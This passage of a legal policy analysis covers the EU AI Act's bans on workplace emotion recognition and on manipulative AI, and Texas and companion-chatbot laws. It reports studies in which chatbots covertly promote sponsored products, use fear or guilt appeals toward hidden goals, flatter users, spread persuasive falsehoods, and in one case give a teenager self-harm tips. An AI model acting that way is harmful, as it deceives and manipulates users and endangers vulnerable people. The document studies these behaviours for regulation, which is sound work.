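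The wording of the Act suggests that the ban is not limited to biometric data. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, but the ban does not use that term. The very next ban, Article 5(1)(g), covers systems that categorise people "based on their biometric data", so the legislators knew how to include this condition when they wanted it. The purpose of the ban also counts against the Commission's reading. Recital 44 refers to the imbalance of power at work and in education, and that imbalance is the same whether a manager reads an employee's mood from her messages or from her face.

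Reading the ban consistently with the definition also widens it in one respect. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, but the Commission reads it as covering intentions too, because the definition does. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the ban extends so far. Its example is software that uses an employee's facial expressions in meetings to predict that he is about to resign. The Dutch data protection authority shares the Commission's reading.

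The text seems to better support the case against the biometric condition. The condition exempts harmless writing tools from the ban, but it also exempts the surveillance of staff messages. Legislators could have protected the writing tools in other ways, for example by allowing tools whose results only the employee sees.

The meaning of "biometric data" is also disputed. Under EU data protection law, data from a face or voice are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition omits that requirement, and the Commission relies on the difference to interpret the ban broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted "in the light of" data protection law. If a court adopted the stricter definition, the ban might not cover a classroom camera that labels faces as bored but cannot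 identify the students.

### Settings, exceptions and physical states

The Commission interprets both workplaces and education broadly. A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. Education includes private schools, vocational training, online courses and admissions. A school may not require its students to use a language app that recognises emotions, although an adult may use the same app to learn Spanish at home.

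Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, points out in its guidance, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025), that Article 5(1)(f) specifies where the ban applies but not whom it protects. Taken literally, the ban would protect a customer in a shop, since a shop is a workplace. The agency concludes that the ban protects only workers, students and people in similar positions, because the recital cites unequal power as a reason for the ban.

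The Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product is a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets EU requirements. Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions can fall under the medical exception, but software that looks for burnout or depression among staff does not. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use emotion recognition to prevent theft. An employer may measure the stress of someone who works with dangerous chemicals if a lapse of concentration would create a specific danger, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance.

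Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition. The Danish agency adds a high pulse and muscle tension to these physical states, but counts stress as an emotion. It admits that physical states and emotions are often closely connected, since anger can raise the pulse. A wristband that reports a pulse of 120 is therefore outside the ban unless it uses that reading to label the wearer "anxious".

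The recital also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless it is used to infer an emotion. The Commission's example is a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. If the software inferred that a newsreader was happy, it would be recognising an emotion.

This exclusion makes the ban easier to avoid. A software company can sell a supermarket a count of each cashier's smiles and leave the manager to infer who is unhappy. The cashiers would feel much the same pressure to smile as they would under a happiness score. The Commission warns companies against avoiding the ban by relabelling an emotion as an "attitude", but the company would not be relabelling anything by selling a smile count, since that is what the software measures.

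### What applies outside the ban

Emotion recognition from biometric data is lawful in most other settings, but it is on the high-risk list. Although the high-risk requirements don't apply yet, organisations that use it must already tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, under Article 50(3).

Both sets of rules use the definition in Article 3(39), so they also exclude a tool that works only from text. It may still be high-risk under a separate entry on the list if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. Data protection law also applies whenever the tool processes personal data. The Act's bans on manipulation can apply to a system that plays on people's emotions and causes significant harm.

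Member states may also protect workers more strongly than the Act does. The Commission's example is a national law that removes the medical exception at work. A country could likewise ban employers from analysing the emotions in staff messages, whatever the Court of Justice decides about biometric data.

### Six tools under two readings

The table compares the bare wording of the ban with the Commission's interpretation. The entries for the bare wording assume that no medical or safety exception applies.

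| Tool | Bare wording | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Voice analysis that rates the anger of call-centre staff | Banned | Banned, apart from private training |
| The same tool applied to customers | Arguable, since a call centre is a workplace | Lawful but high-risk |
| Sentiment analysis of staff messages | Banned | Outside the ban |
| A language model that infers mood from staff chat | Banned if a mood counts as an emotion | Outside the ban if it uses only text |
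| A camera that detects a driver's fatigue | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| A tool that tells people how nervous they sound when speaking in public | Banned at work or in education | Lawful if the results can't affect the person's job or grades |

The ban on inferring call-centre workers' emotions from their voices fits its purpose well. An employee who depends on the job can't easily refuse the analysis, and a wrong score could keep her from being promoted.

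Customers can usually hang up, which is some reason to treat them differently from employees. But someone disputing a charge with his only bank may not feel free to hang up, and the software is no more accurate on his voice than on an employee's. A manager could also use the software to rank call-centre workers by how angry their customers sound. The workers would then be judged using emotion recognition, even though the software never inferred their own emotions.

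The Commission's reading makes the ban too narrow, most clearly by excluding sentiment analysis of staff messages. The employer learns the same kind of thing from this analysis as from a camera and has the same power to act on it. The Danish agency also excludes written content, but its examples of biometric data include "sprogbrug", or use of language, alongside tone of voice and facial expressions. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers transcripts. If a transcript counts as written text, a call centre could avoid the ban by converting its calls to text and searching the words for signs of irritation.

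*California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) describes a California bill with broader wording than the European ban. Assembly Bill 1883 would stop employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states. A surveillance tool can be any system that collects data on employees, including their communications, by means other than direct observation. Santiago mentions no requirement that the data be biometric, so the bill would apparently cover the analysis of staff messages. Penalties would be up to $500 per violation, far lower than in Europe. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2026, and it was awaiting the governor's signature on 2 October.

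A language model can also be used to infer emotions when its provider doesn't sell it for that purpose. A manager can paste a month of team chat into a general office assistant and ask who seems resentful. On the ban's literal wording, the employer would then be using an AI system to infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool. It also notes that nobody has explained whether a mood counts as an emotion.

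But the bare wording would also cover an assistant that notices an employee's frustration and replies more patiently, which hardly seems like surveillance. The important difference is that the manager learns something about the employee only in the first case. Neither the biometric condition nor the bare wording distinguishes the two cases.

Under either reading, the ban does not cover the fatigue camera, which makes sense because a sleeping driver can kill someone. If the same camera also reported that the driver was angry, it would be inferring an emotion, and the employer would have to show that detecting anger was necessary for safety.

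The public-speaking tool is harmless if an employee uses it to practise and nobody else sees the results. The Commission's guidelines allow this kind of personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff and don't affect the working relationship. They make a similar allowance for role-play in education, such as training for actors or teachers. Both allowances are sensible, but neither appears in Article 5(1)(f), so a company that relies on them has only the guidelines to support its position.

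### Whether software can infer an emotion

The scientific case for the ban comes largely from research on faces. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed that research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), which the Commission cites in a footnote. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary with culture and situation, and that a scowl often means something other than anger.

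Recital 44 lists three shortcomings that the review had also identified. The first is limited reliability, because the same emotion doesn't consistently produce the same facial movements. The second is a lack of specificity, because the same movements can accompany different emotions or none. The third is limited generalisability, because results from one culture or setting may not hold in another.

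Unequal power between the people using the technology and the people subjected to it explains the choice of workplaces and schools better than unreliability does. Unreliability alone does not easily explain why legislators left customers out of the ban's protection or allowed the technology for safety, where a mistake could be dangerous. The concern about unequal power applies equally to systems that infer emotions from text.

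The review dealt with faces, so it can't show how well a language model reads emotions from words. An employee may write that she is furious, which leaves little to infer, or she may write politely to a manager she resents. Accuracy is also hard to measure. If researchers compare a model's answers with human readers' judgements, a high score shows only that the model agrees with those readers, who may be wrong about the writer. Better accuracy wouldn't necessarily make such a tool more acceptable at work, because the employer would learn more about feelings the employee had chosen to keep private.

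Another objection is that the word "infer" suggests that a definite inner state exists and that outward behaviour reveals it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) calls this the "inner-outer correspondence" assumption and criticises it in the way organisations talk about AI agents. It argues that an agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the states that the same behaviour would indicate in a human, and that such inferences are imperfect even for humans. Employees certainly have feelings, so for them the only doubt is whether behaviour reveals those feelings. A score of "82% angry" may describe a pattern in an employee's voice without revealing anything about her anger.

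This matters because a company could argue that its product doesn't infer emotions if it does so badly. The Danish guidance gives that argument some support, since the Digitaliseringsstyrelsen says that, to be covered, a system must be able to infer emotions with a certain degree of certainty. Yet in the same document the agency justifies the ban by the minimal reliability of such systems. Taken literally, its test would exempt the least accurate products. The Commission's exclusion of AI systems that perform no better than a simple rule has the same fault.

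The ban is better read as covering systems whose purpose is to attribute an emotion to a person, whether or not they get the emotion right. Recital 44, in which the legislators explain the ban, supports this reading because it refers to systems "aiming to identify or infer emotions".

### Enforcement so far

Before the AI Act existed, Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotion in the voices of customers and employees on recorded calls. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it about €700,000, also before the Act, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The authority also ordered the bank to stop processing the data unless it could show that it had limited the data properly, assessed the risks and found a valid legal basis.

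The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority told the bank to stop analysing emotions in the recordings. It also required the bank to weigh interests separately for employees, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, and still found serious breaches. It could therefore protect both groups without deciding the questions on which the AI Act's ban depends. But data protection law requires interests to be weighed case by case, which gives employers less certainty beforehand than an outright ban.

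As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(f). Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, is responsible for enforcing this ban and several others, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other sectors.

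The case that comes closest to applying the ban is Italian and concerned a tool that analyzes only text. Myndoor, a small company near Milan, sells a plug-in for the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Employees who choose to turn it on receive an estimate of their own stress based on the wording of their messages. Employers who pay for the service can't see individual results, but they could request a weekly group report if at least ten employees were using the plug-in. Only one company had received such a report.

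Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found no proof that any employer had processed its employees' personal data in this way and imposed no fine. But in its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), the Garante formally warned that future reports to employers would probably break data protection law and Italian rules on workers' dignity. An employer might be able to work out who was in the group, particularly in a small organisation. The Garante did not assess whether the stress estimates were accurate, though it cautioned that language models can amplify biases and make errors that are hard to detect.

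PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) describes the warning as covering the AI Act as well as data protection law. The warning itself cites only data protection provisions, but the Garante mentions Article 5(1)(f) in its reasoning and interprets the ban as preventing employers from receiving information that AI has inferred about their staff. The Garante doesn't mention any biometric condition, although a text-only tool would fall outside the ban under the Commission's guidelines.

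In another respect, the Garante reads the ban more narrowly than it is written. Article 5(1)(f) bans the sale and use of systems that infer emotions at work, whoever sees the results, and the Commission says that general stress monitoring doesn't qualify for the medical exception. Read literally, the article might therefore make Myndoor's plug-in unlawful even if only the employee saw each estimate. The Garante instead welcomed employers' lack of access to individual data. Its approach would allow the private stress check and the public-speaking tool, and it would stop a manager from searching staff messages for signs of resentment.

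## The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU AI Act's two bans on manipulation apply only if the manipulation causes serious harm or is likely to. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques used on anyone. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply in any setting, unlike the ban on emotion recognition, which depends on where an organisation uses the software.

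Both bans require "significant harm", which the Act doesn't define. Some systems do very little harm to each person but a great deal in total, and it is unclear whether the bans cover them.

### The conditions in Article 5(1)(a)

The ban applies only if a system that someone sells or uses meets every condition in the table. The European Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

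| Condition | Wording of the Act | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Includes images flashed too fast to notice, methods that exploit mental biases, and false or misleading information |
| Distorted behaviour | "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" | A substantial influence, which nobody need have intended |
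| Impaired judgement | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | A much weaker grasp of the options, risks and benefits |
| Changed decision | "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" | A likely change is enough |
| Harm | "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm | Serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm |

An authority would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the group it is aimed at. If the system tailors its approach to each user, the authority can instead consider the effect on a particular person.

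Ordinary persuasion is lawful. In the Commission's view, persuaders are open about what the system is doing, give accurate information and leave people free to decide, while manipulators usually act covertly and against people's interests. A language-learning app may even use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and agree. A shop manipulates its customers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

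Openness may protect people less than this distinction suggests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. They had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as "sponsored", so these were no better than the rest. Of the readers who used a search engine that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. Of those whose chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

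In another version, the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing. It was less effective, at 40.7%, but only about 15% of readers noticed any bias. That chatbot would probably meet the ban's first condition, and it changed people's choices. Article 5(1)(a) would still not prohibit it, because choosing a slightly less suitable e-book is not a significant harm.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

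The Commission reads the ban as covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. Its reason is that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training in which people rate its answers, since a manipulative answer may earn a high rating. Texas's AI law, by contrast, requires intent.

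The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. It treats a chatbot's factual errors similarly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but it is stricter about chatbots meant for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

The wording gives this reading some support, because the ban applies even to a system that only has the "effect" of distorting behaviour. But if no person needs a purpose, the word "purposefully" seems to add nothing. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret all the Article 5 bans narrowly, since they carry the highest fines. A company could reasonably object that this reading broadens the ban instead.

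Incidental manipulation is also difficult to distinguish from the kind the ban covers. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one version, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses in the first version contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% in the second, where the model had not been told to use any.

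A rate of about one response in eleven seems too high to call incidental, though the researchers chose the hidden goal. An authority would also need separate evidence that the technique worked. In most comparisons, the model told to manipulate was no more persuasive than the other version, and people who saw appeals to fear or guilt were slightly less likely to move towards the model's position.

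### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) is easier to satisfy. It doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique, and an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to decide. The Commission explains that vulnerable people are already less able to protect themselves. The system must still exploit their vulnerability, materially distort their behaviour, and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture.

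The ban protects children under 18, older people, people with disabilities and people in a "specific social or economic situation". The last group includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission also includes people in temporary difficulty, such as those who are unemployed or have too much debt.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) leaves out loneliness, on the grounds that anyone can be lonely. Only the ban in Article 5(1)(a), which has stricter conditions, can therefore apply to a company that exploits a 50-year-old's loneliness. This gap matters most for companion chatbots, for which some American states have written separate laws.

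### Small harms and large totals

The Commission lists several factors that make harm significant, including its severity, how long it lasts, whether it builds up over time and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't normally count as significant. The guidelines are less clear about how the number of people affected matters. In paragraph 91, the Commission says that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". In paragraph 92, it says that this number is also relevant.

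If a shopping chatbot tricks ten million people into wasting €3 each, they lose €30 million in total, but no individual loses a significant amount, so the chatbot is lawful under paragraph 91. Paragraph 92 might help to show that the harm is significant, but probably only where each person's loss is already close to significant, because otherwise paragraph 91 would have no effect.

Now suppose a different chatbot tricks one in every ten thousand of its ten million users into losing €30,000. The losses again total €30 million, or €3 per user on average, but this chatbot could well be illegal because a thousand people suffer a serious loss. The Commission takes this approach to a well-being chatbot that encourages dangerous exercise. It says the ban applies if the provider could expect "certain users" to follow the advice and come to serious harm, and took no suitable precautions.

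So the guidelines can address rare, severe harm but are poorly suited to slight harm that affects many people. Article 5(1)(a) allows a broader reading, since it mentions significant harm to a "group of persons" as well as to a person. Ten million customers who together lost €30 million have arguably suffered significant harm as a group. Paragraph 91 of the guidelines seems to rule out this reading, but the guidelines don't bind a court.

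### Three systems under the bans

The table applies the conditions of Article 5(1)(a) to a chatbot that flatters a user into a bad investment and a chatbot that slightly shifts many voters' opinions, and the conditions of Article 5(1)(b) to an advertising system that targets people in debt.

| Condition | Flattering chatbot | Voter chatbot | Adverts to people in debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique, or exploited vulnerability | Arguable | Fails if honest, met if it deceives | Met |
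| Materially distorted behaviour | Met if flattery swayed the choice | Doubtful for a slight shift | Met if the adverts lead people to borrow |
| Impaired ability to decide | Met if the user loses sight of the risks | Fails if honest, arguable if it deceives | Not required |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Possible but hard to prove | Met for a few voters at most | Not a separate condition |
| Significant harm | Met if the user loses much of their savings | Probably fails | Met if the loans are ruinous |
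| Likely result | Depends on who built it and why | Lawful | Banned |

### The flattering chatbot

Chatbots normally flatter their users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages to 102 language models beyond the two in their main experiment. Each message described a decision and the user's leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for that leaning than against it. If one-sided encouragement counted as a manipulative technique, all of these models would meet that condition of the ban, and only its other conditions would keep them lawful.

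Users' preferences partly explain why chatbots flatter them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47. A developer who trains a model on such ratings may make it flattering without intending to. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated an extra-flattering chatbot as slightly less useful than an ordinary one.

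The main experiment tested how flattery affects decisions. About 1,500 American adults each made ten choices from a set of thirty, such as how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

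The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of the arguments it raised, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push those choices apart. The choices probably converged because people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. The extra-flattering chatbot supported the user's leaning in 77% of its arguments, and choices ended up about as far apart as when people decided alone.

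What the result means for the ban depends on how "otherwise" is read in "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The more flattering chatbot made no detectable difference compared with having no chatbot, but it kept people nearer to their first inclination than the ordinary chatbot did. The comparison with the ordinary chatbot fits the Act better, because the ban is about what the technique causes, so the natural alternative is the same system without the technique.

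These are averages from conversations of no more than four minutes, usually with small sums at stake. An individual investor could be swayed much more easily than average, especially over several months. Some evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots make people more confident in their own ideas. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that users of a standard GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident in their own hypothesis about a number rule, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Greater confidence could lead someone to invest more, but this result doesn't show that it does.

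A chatbot that promotes one investment can influence people's financial choices. In a finance experiment, Akbulut and colleagues had people divide an imaginary $1,000 or a similar sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Compared with people who read cards with one-sided arguments, those who talked to the model were more likely to switch towards the fund it promoted and to stake a bonus payment on their choice. The researchers suggest that the conversation may have helped people understand the technical details. If so, part of the effect came from informing people, which is lawful.

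Whether the ban covers a chatbot's flattery is likely to depend on who built the chatbot. If a broker designs one to flatter clients into buying a product that could wipe out their savings, it probably meets every condition of the ban. If a general assistant praises a user's own foolish plan and the user loses just as much money, its provider can argue that it took precautions, that it couldn't have foreseen the loss and that the flattery was incidental.

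### The chatbot that shifts voters

In the largest of these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models moved opinion by 9.4 points on average compared with a control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9.

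The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which the Commission gives as an example of manipulation, added less than half a point on average. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

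*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human experts in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Participants were very poor at noticing when either side said something false. When the researchers recontacted participants in the political experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

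An honest campaign chatbot does not meet the first condition of the ban, however many people it persuades, because it uses lawful persuasion. A chatbot that misleads voters probably meets that condition. The provider could call the falsehoods accidental errors, but that excuse is weak for a system built for an election.

The next conditions are harder to meet. A lasting shift of about two points looks like the minor influence that the Commission excludes, but some people can change much more than the average. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it straight after talking to a model. Some of them presumably did change their minds, although the survey doesn't show how they would vote.

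The harm condition could then keep the misleading chatbot outside the ban. If the chatbot talks to a million voters and makes 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 20,000 votes, which can decide a close election. But the 10,000 people who switched haven't lost money or become ill, and the other 990,000 voted as they would have anyway. The Commission mentions broader harm to society, but mainly as something that can add to physical, psychological or financial harm.

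An authority could argue that the electorate is a group and that deceiving it is a significant harm in itself, since protecting democracy is one of the Act's aims. The authority would have to avoid treating the election result as the harm, because it would then be deciding which candidate should have won.

Other EU laws fill only part of this gap. Political advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting ads online. A campaign could avoid that rule by not personalising its chatbot, and the 2025 results suggest it would lose very little persuasive power. The largest online platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, but a campaign can run its own chatbot outside those platforms.

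### Adverts for people in debt

The advertising system is the clearest case because the Commission uses nearly the same example. An algorithm finds people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble and shows them adverts for predatory loans. Even if the adverts are accurate and clearly labelled, the ban applies if the system exploits the borrowers' desperation and leads them into loans that do them significant financial harm. The same system would be lawful if it used the same data to offer those people free debt advice.

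Slight harm is also less of an obstacle here. A €15 fee is trivial to most people, but someone already behind on the rent may not be able to pay it, and repeated fees add up. The Commission's emphasis on vulnerability and cumulative effects lets an authority consider this.

It is hard to prove that a system exploits debt. Many advertising systems learn who is likely to respond without being told to look for people in debt. The Commission says that a system with an accidental bias doesn't automatically exploit anyone, but that a company may do so if it knows about the likely harm and does nothing. It counts close proxies for poverty, such as postcodes, but not general facts such as the model of a person's phone or how often they travel. A system that combines hundreds of these general facts could find the same borrowers, even if no single fact reveals that a person is in debt.

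### Whether the threshold is too high

One argument for a broader ban is that manipulation is wrong even when it does no further damage. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm", because manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason, whatever the outcome. They also warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They criticise the reliance on outcomes because testers can observe how a model behaves before its release, but can't ethically cause significant harm to volunteers to find out whether it is likely. Experiments can show that a system changes people's choices, but an authority has to infer the serious harm from other evidence.

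The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover ordinary advertising, therapy and teaching, all of which are meant to change what people do. The Commission gives two examples of uses that could then be banned. One is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking and causes them some stress. The other is security training that sends employees fake phishing messages, which only works if it deceives them.

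This reply is right about those two cases but claims too much. Honest adverts and open teaching would remain lawful under any threshold, because they don't use manipulative or deceptive techniques. The legislators also state in recital 29 that the bans don't affect lawful medical treatment and that advertising is not manipulative in itself. A lower threshold would mainly affect products that deceive people or influence them covertly. EU consumer law already bans misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm, but it doesn't protect voters.

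Legislators could address the central problem with a narrower change that keeps the word "significant" but lets authorities add up small losses when a system has used a covert or deceptive technique. The ban would then cover the chatbot that takes €3 from each of ten million people, but not the therapist or the security trainer, whose work leaves people better off overall. It would cover the dishonest campaign chatbot only if the law also recognised deceiving voters as a harm.

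### Enforcement

It is unclear whether any authority had applied either ban by early December 2026, four months after enforcement began. Anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can also open a case itself. If a national case affects other countries, the authority must inform them and the Commission, which can then decide whether the practice is banned. In a case about a chatbot that cheats millions of people out of a few euros each, the Commission would have to choose between its paragraphs 91 and 92.

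## Texas's intent test and the laws on companion chatbots

The European bans on manipulation depend largely on whether a system does significant harm. Texas instead bans building or using AI with certain intentions. California, New York and China have written rules for one type of product, the companion chatbot, which talks with people as a friend or partner would.

### What Texas bans

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its bans are in chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. The bans in the table apply to private companies, and each requires intent, though the wording varies.

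| What the AI is for | Intent the state must prove |
|---|---|
| Getting people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime | The developer or deployer "intentionally aims" at this |
| Discriminating against a protected class, such as a race or sex | "the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
| Restricting someone's rights under the US Constitution | "sole intent" |
| Making child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | "sole intent" |
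| Holding sexual text conversations while imitating a child | The person must "intentionally develop or distribute" such a system |

The first of these bans doesn't require that anyone be harmed or persuaded, so a developer who releases a chatbot meant to talk people into suicide breaks the law even if every user ignores it. But the ban covers only self-harm, violence and crime. It wouldn't apply to a chatbot designed to make lonely people spend their savings on virtual gifts, unless the scheme was also meant to lead them into crime.

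"Criminal activity" is a broad term, too. A campaign group's chatbot that urges supporters to block a road in protest is encouraging a crime, just like one that recruits burglars. The Act bars interpretations that restrict free speech, so a court might spare the campaigners, but the wording of the ban doesn't distinguish between the two chatbots.

### Why intent protects general tools

A general assistant answers questions from millions of people, and its developer can't foresee every case in which someone will use the answers to do harm. Under an intent test, the developer knows in advance that the product is lawful unless someone built it to cause one of the listed harms. Texas also gives companies a separate defence when other people use their systems in a prohibited way.

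The same test leaves out harm that nobody planned. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). If a similar case arose in Texas, the state would have to show that the company developed or deployed its chatbot with the aim of encouraging self-harm. Hardly any company would have that aim. A chatbot is much more likely to pick up such behaviour from its training, and the Texas ban doesn't cover harm that arises this way.

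The outcome is less clear if a company finds out about the behaviour and leaves the chatbot running. The company knows that some users are at risk, but its aim is to keep a popular product online. Some areas of law treat people as intending a result they know is practically certain. The word "aims" suggests that Texas requires more than knowledge, so a court could well decide that the company had not broken the law.

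On platforms where users create their own characters, a user could write one whose purpose is to urge people to starve themselves. That user might have the forbidden intent, but the platform could rely on the defence about misuse by others, even if it had never looked for such characters.

Texas legislators knew that AI systems could cause harm by accident. In a statement of intent published by the Texas Legislature, the bill's sponsor cited testimony about systems that "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias" or make mistakes. An earlier bill with the same title, available on LegiPlex as *H.B. No. 1709* (2025), defined algorithmic discrimination by its effect, as any condition in which a system in use "creates an unlawful discrimination". Under the final Act, a worse outcome for a protected group does not by itself prove intent. An employer whose software rejects far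 more women than men therefore hasn't broken this law unless someone intended that result, though other discrimination laws may still apply.

The "sole intent" bans are the narrowest. The maker of an app that undresses people in photographs could add a tool for trying on clothes and argue that sexual images were only one of its aims. Nearly every commercial developer also intends to make money, so the bans would apply to almost nobody unless courts read "sole intent" as the only intended use. The European ban on AI that makes such images does not require sole intent.

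The ban on chatbots that imitate children in sexual conversations may apply to any company that deliberately released such a system, even if the company didn't intend those conversations. This is because the word "intentionally" comes before "develop or distribute". A company could argue that it must also have intended the conversations. If legislators had applied the wider reading to self-harm as well, the ban could have covered a chatbot that nobody designed to be dangerous.

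### Sixty days to put things right

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so a victim's family cannot. The attorney general must first notify the company in writing and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general may not sue.

Otherwise the penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have fixed
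- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that nobody can fix
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

The Act doesn't explain which violations can't be fixed. One that has caused a death presumably can't be. But if the attorney general discovers, before anyone dies, that a chatbot was designed to encourage suicide, its maker could argue that rewriting the chatbot is a complete fix. A grace period makes sense for companies that break a rule by mistake, but it is harder to justify for bans that cover only intentional violations.

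Intent is also difficult to prove. After a complaint, the attorney general may demand a "high-level description" of a system's purpose, training data and safeguards, but a company is unlikely to describe an unlawful purpose. The attorney general can also ask for other reasonably necessary documents, and internal messages would probably be more useful. The Act presumes that a company took reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. It also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, which at least gives companies a reason to test their systems.

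### How many young people use AI companions

A law that regulates a type of product avoids the problem of proving intent, but legislators then have to define the product. This is difficult because people can also treat an ordinary assistant as a friend.

Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 50% used one regularly, according to Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Such figures will be higher if "companion" includes general assistants than if it covers only companion apps.

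### The definitions in California and New York

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), which contains the law's text, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that users talk to in ordinary language and that gives "adaptive, human-like responses". The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to keep up a relationship over several interactions.

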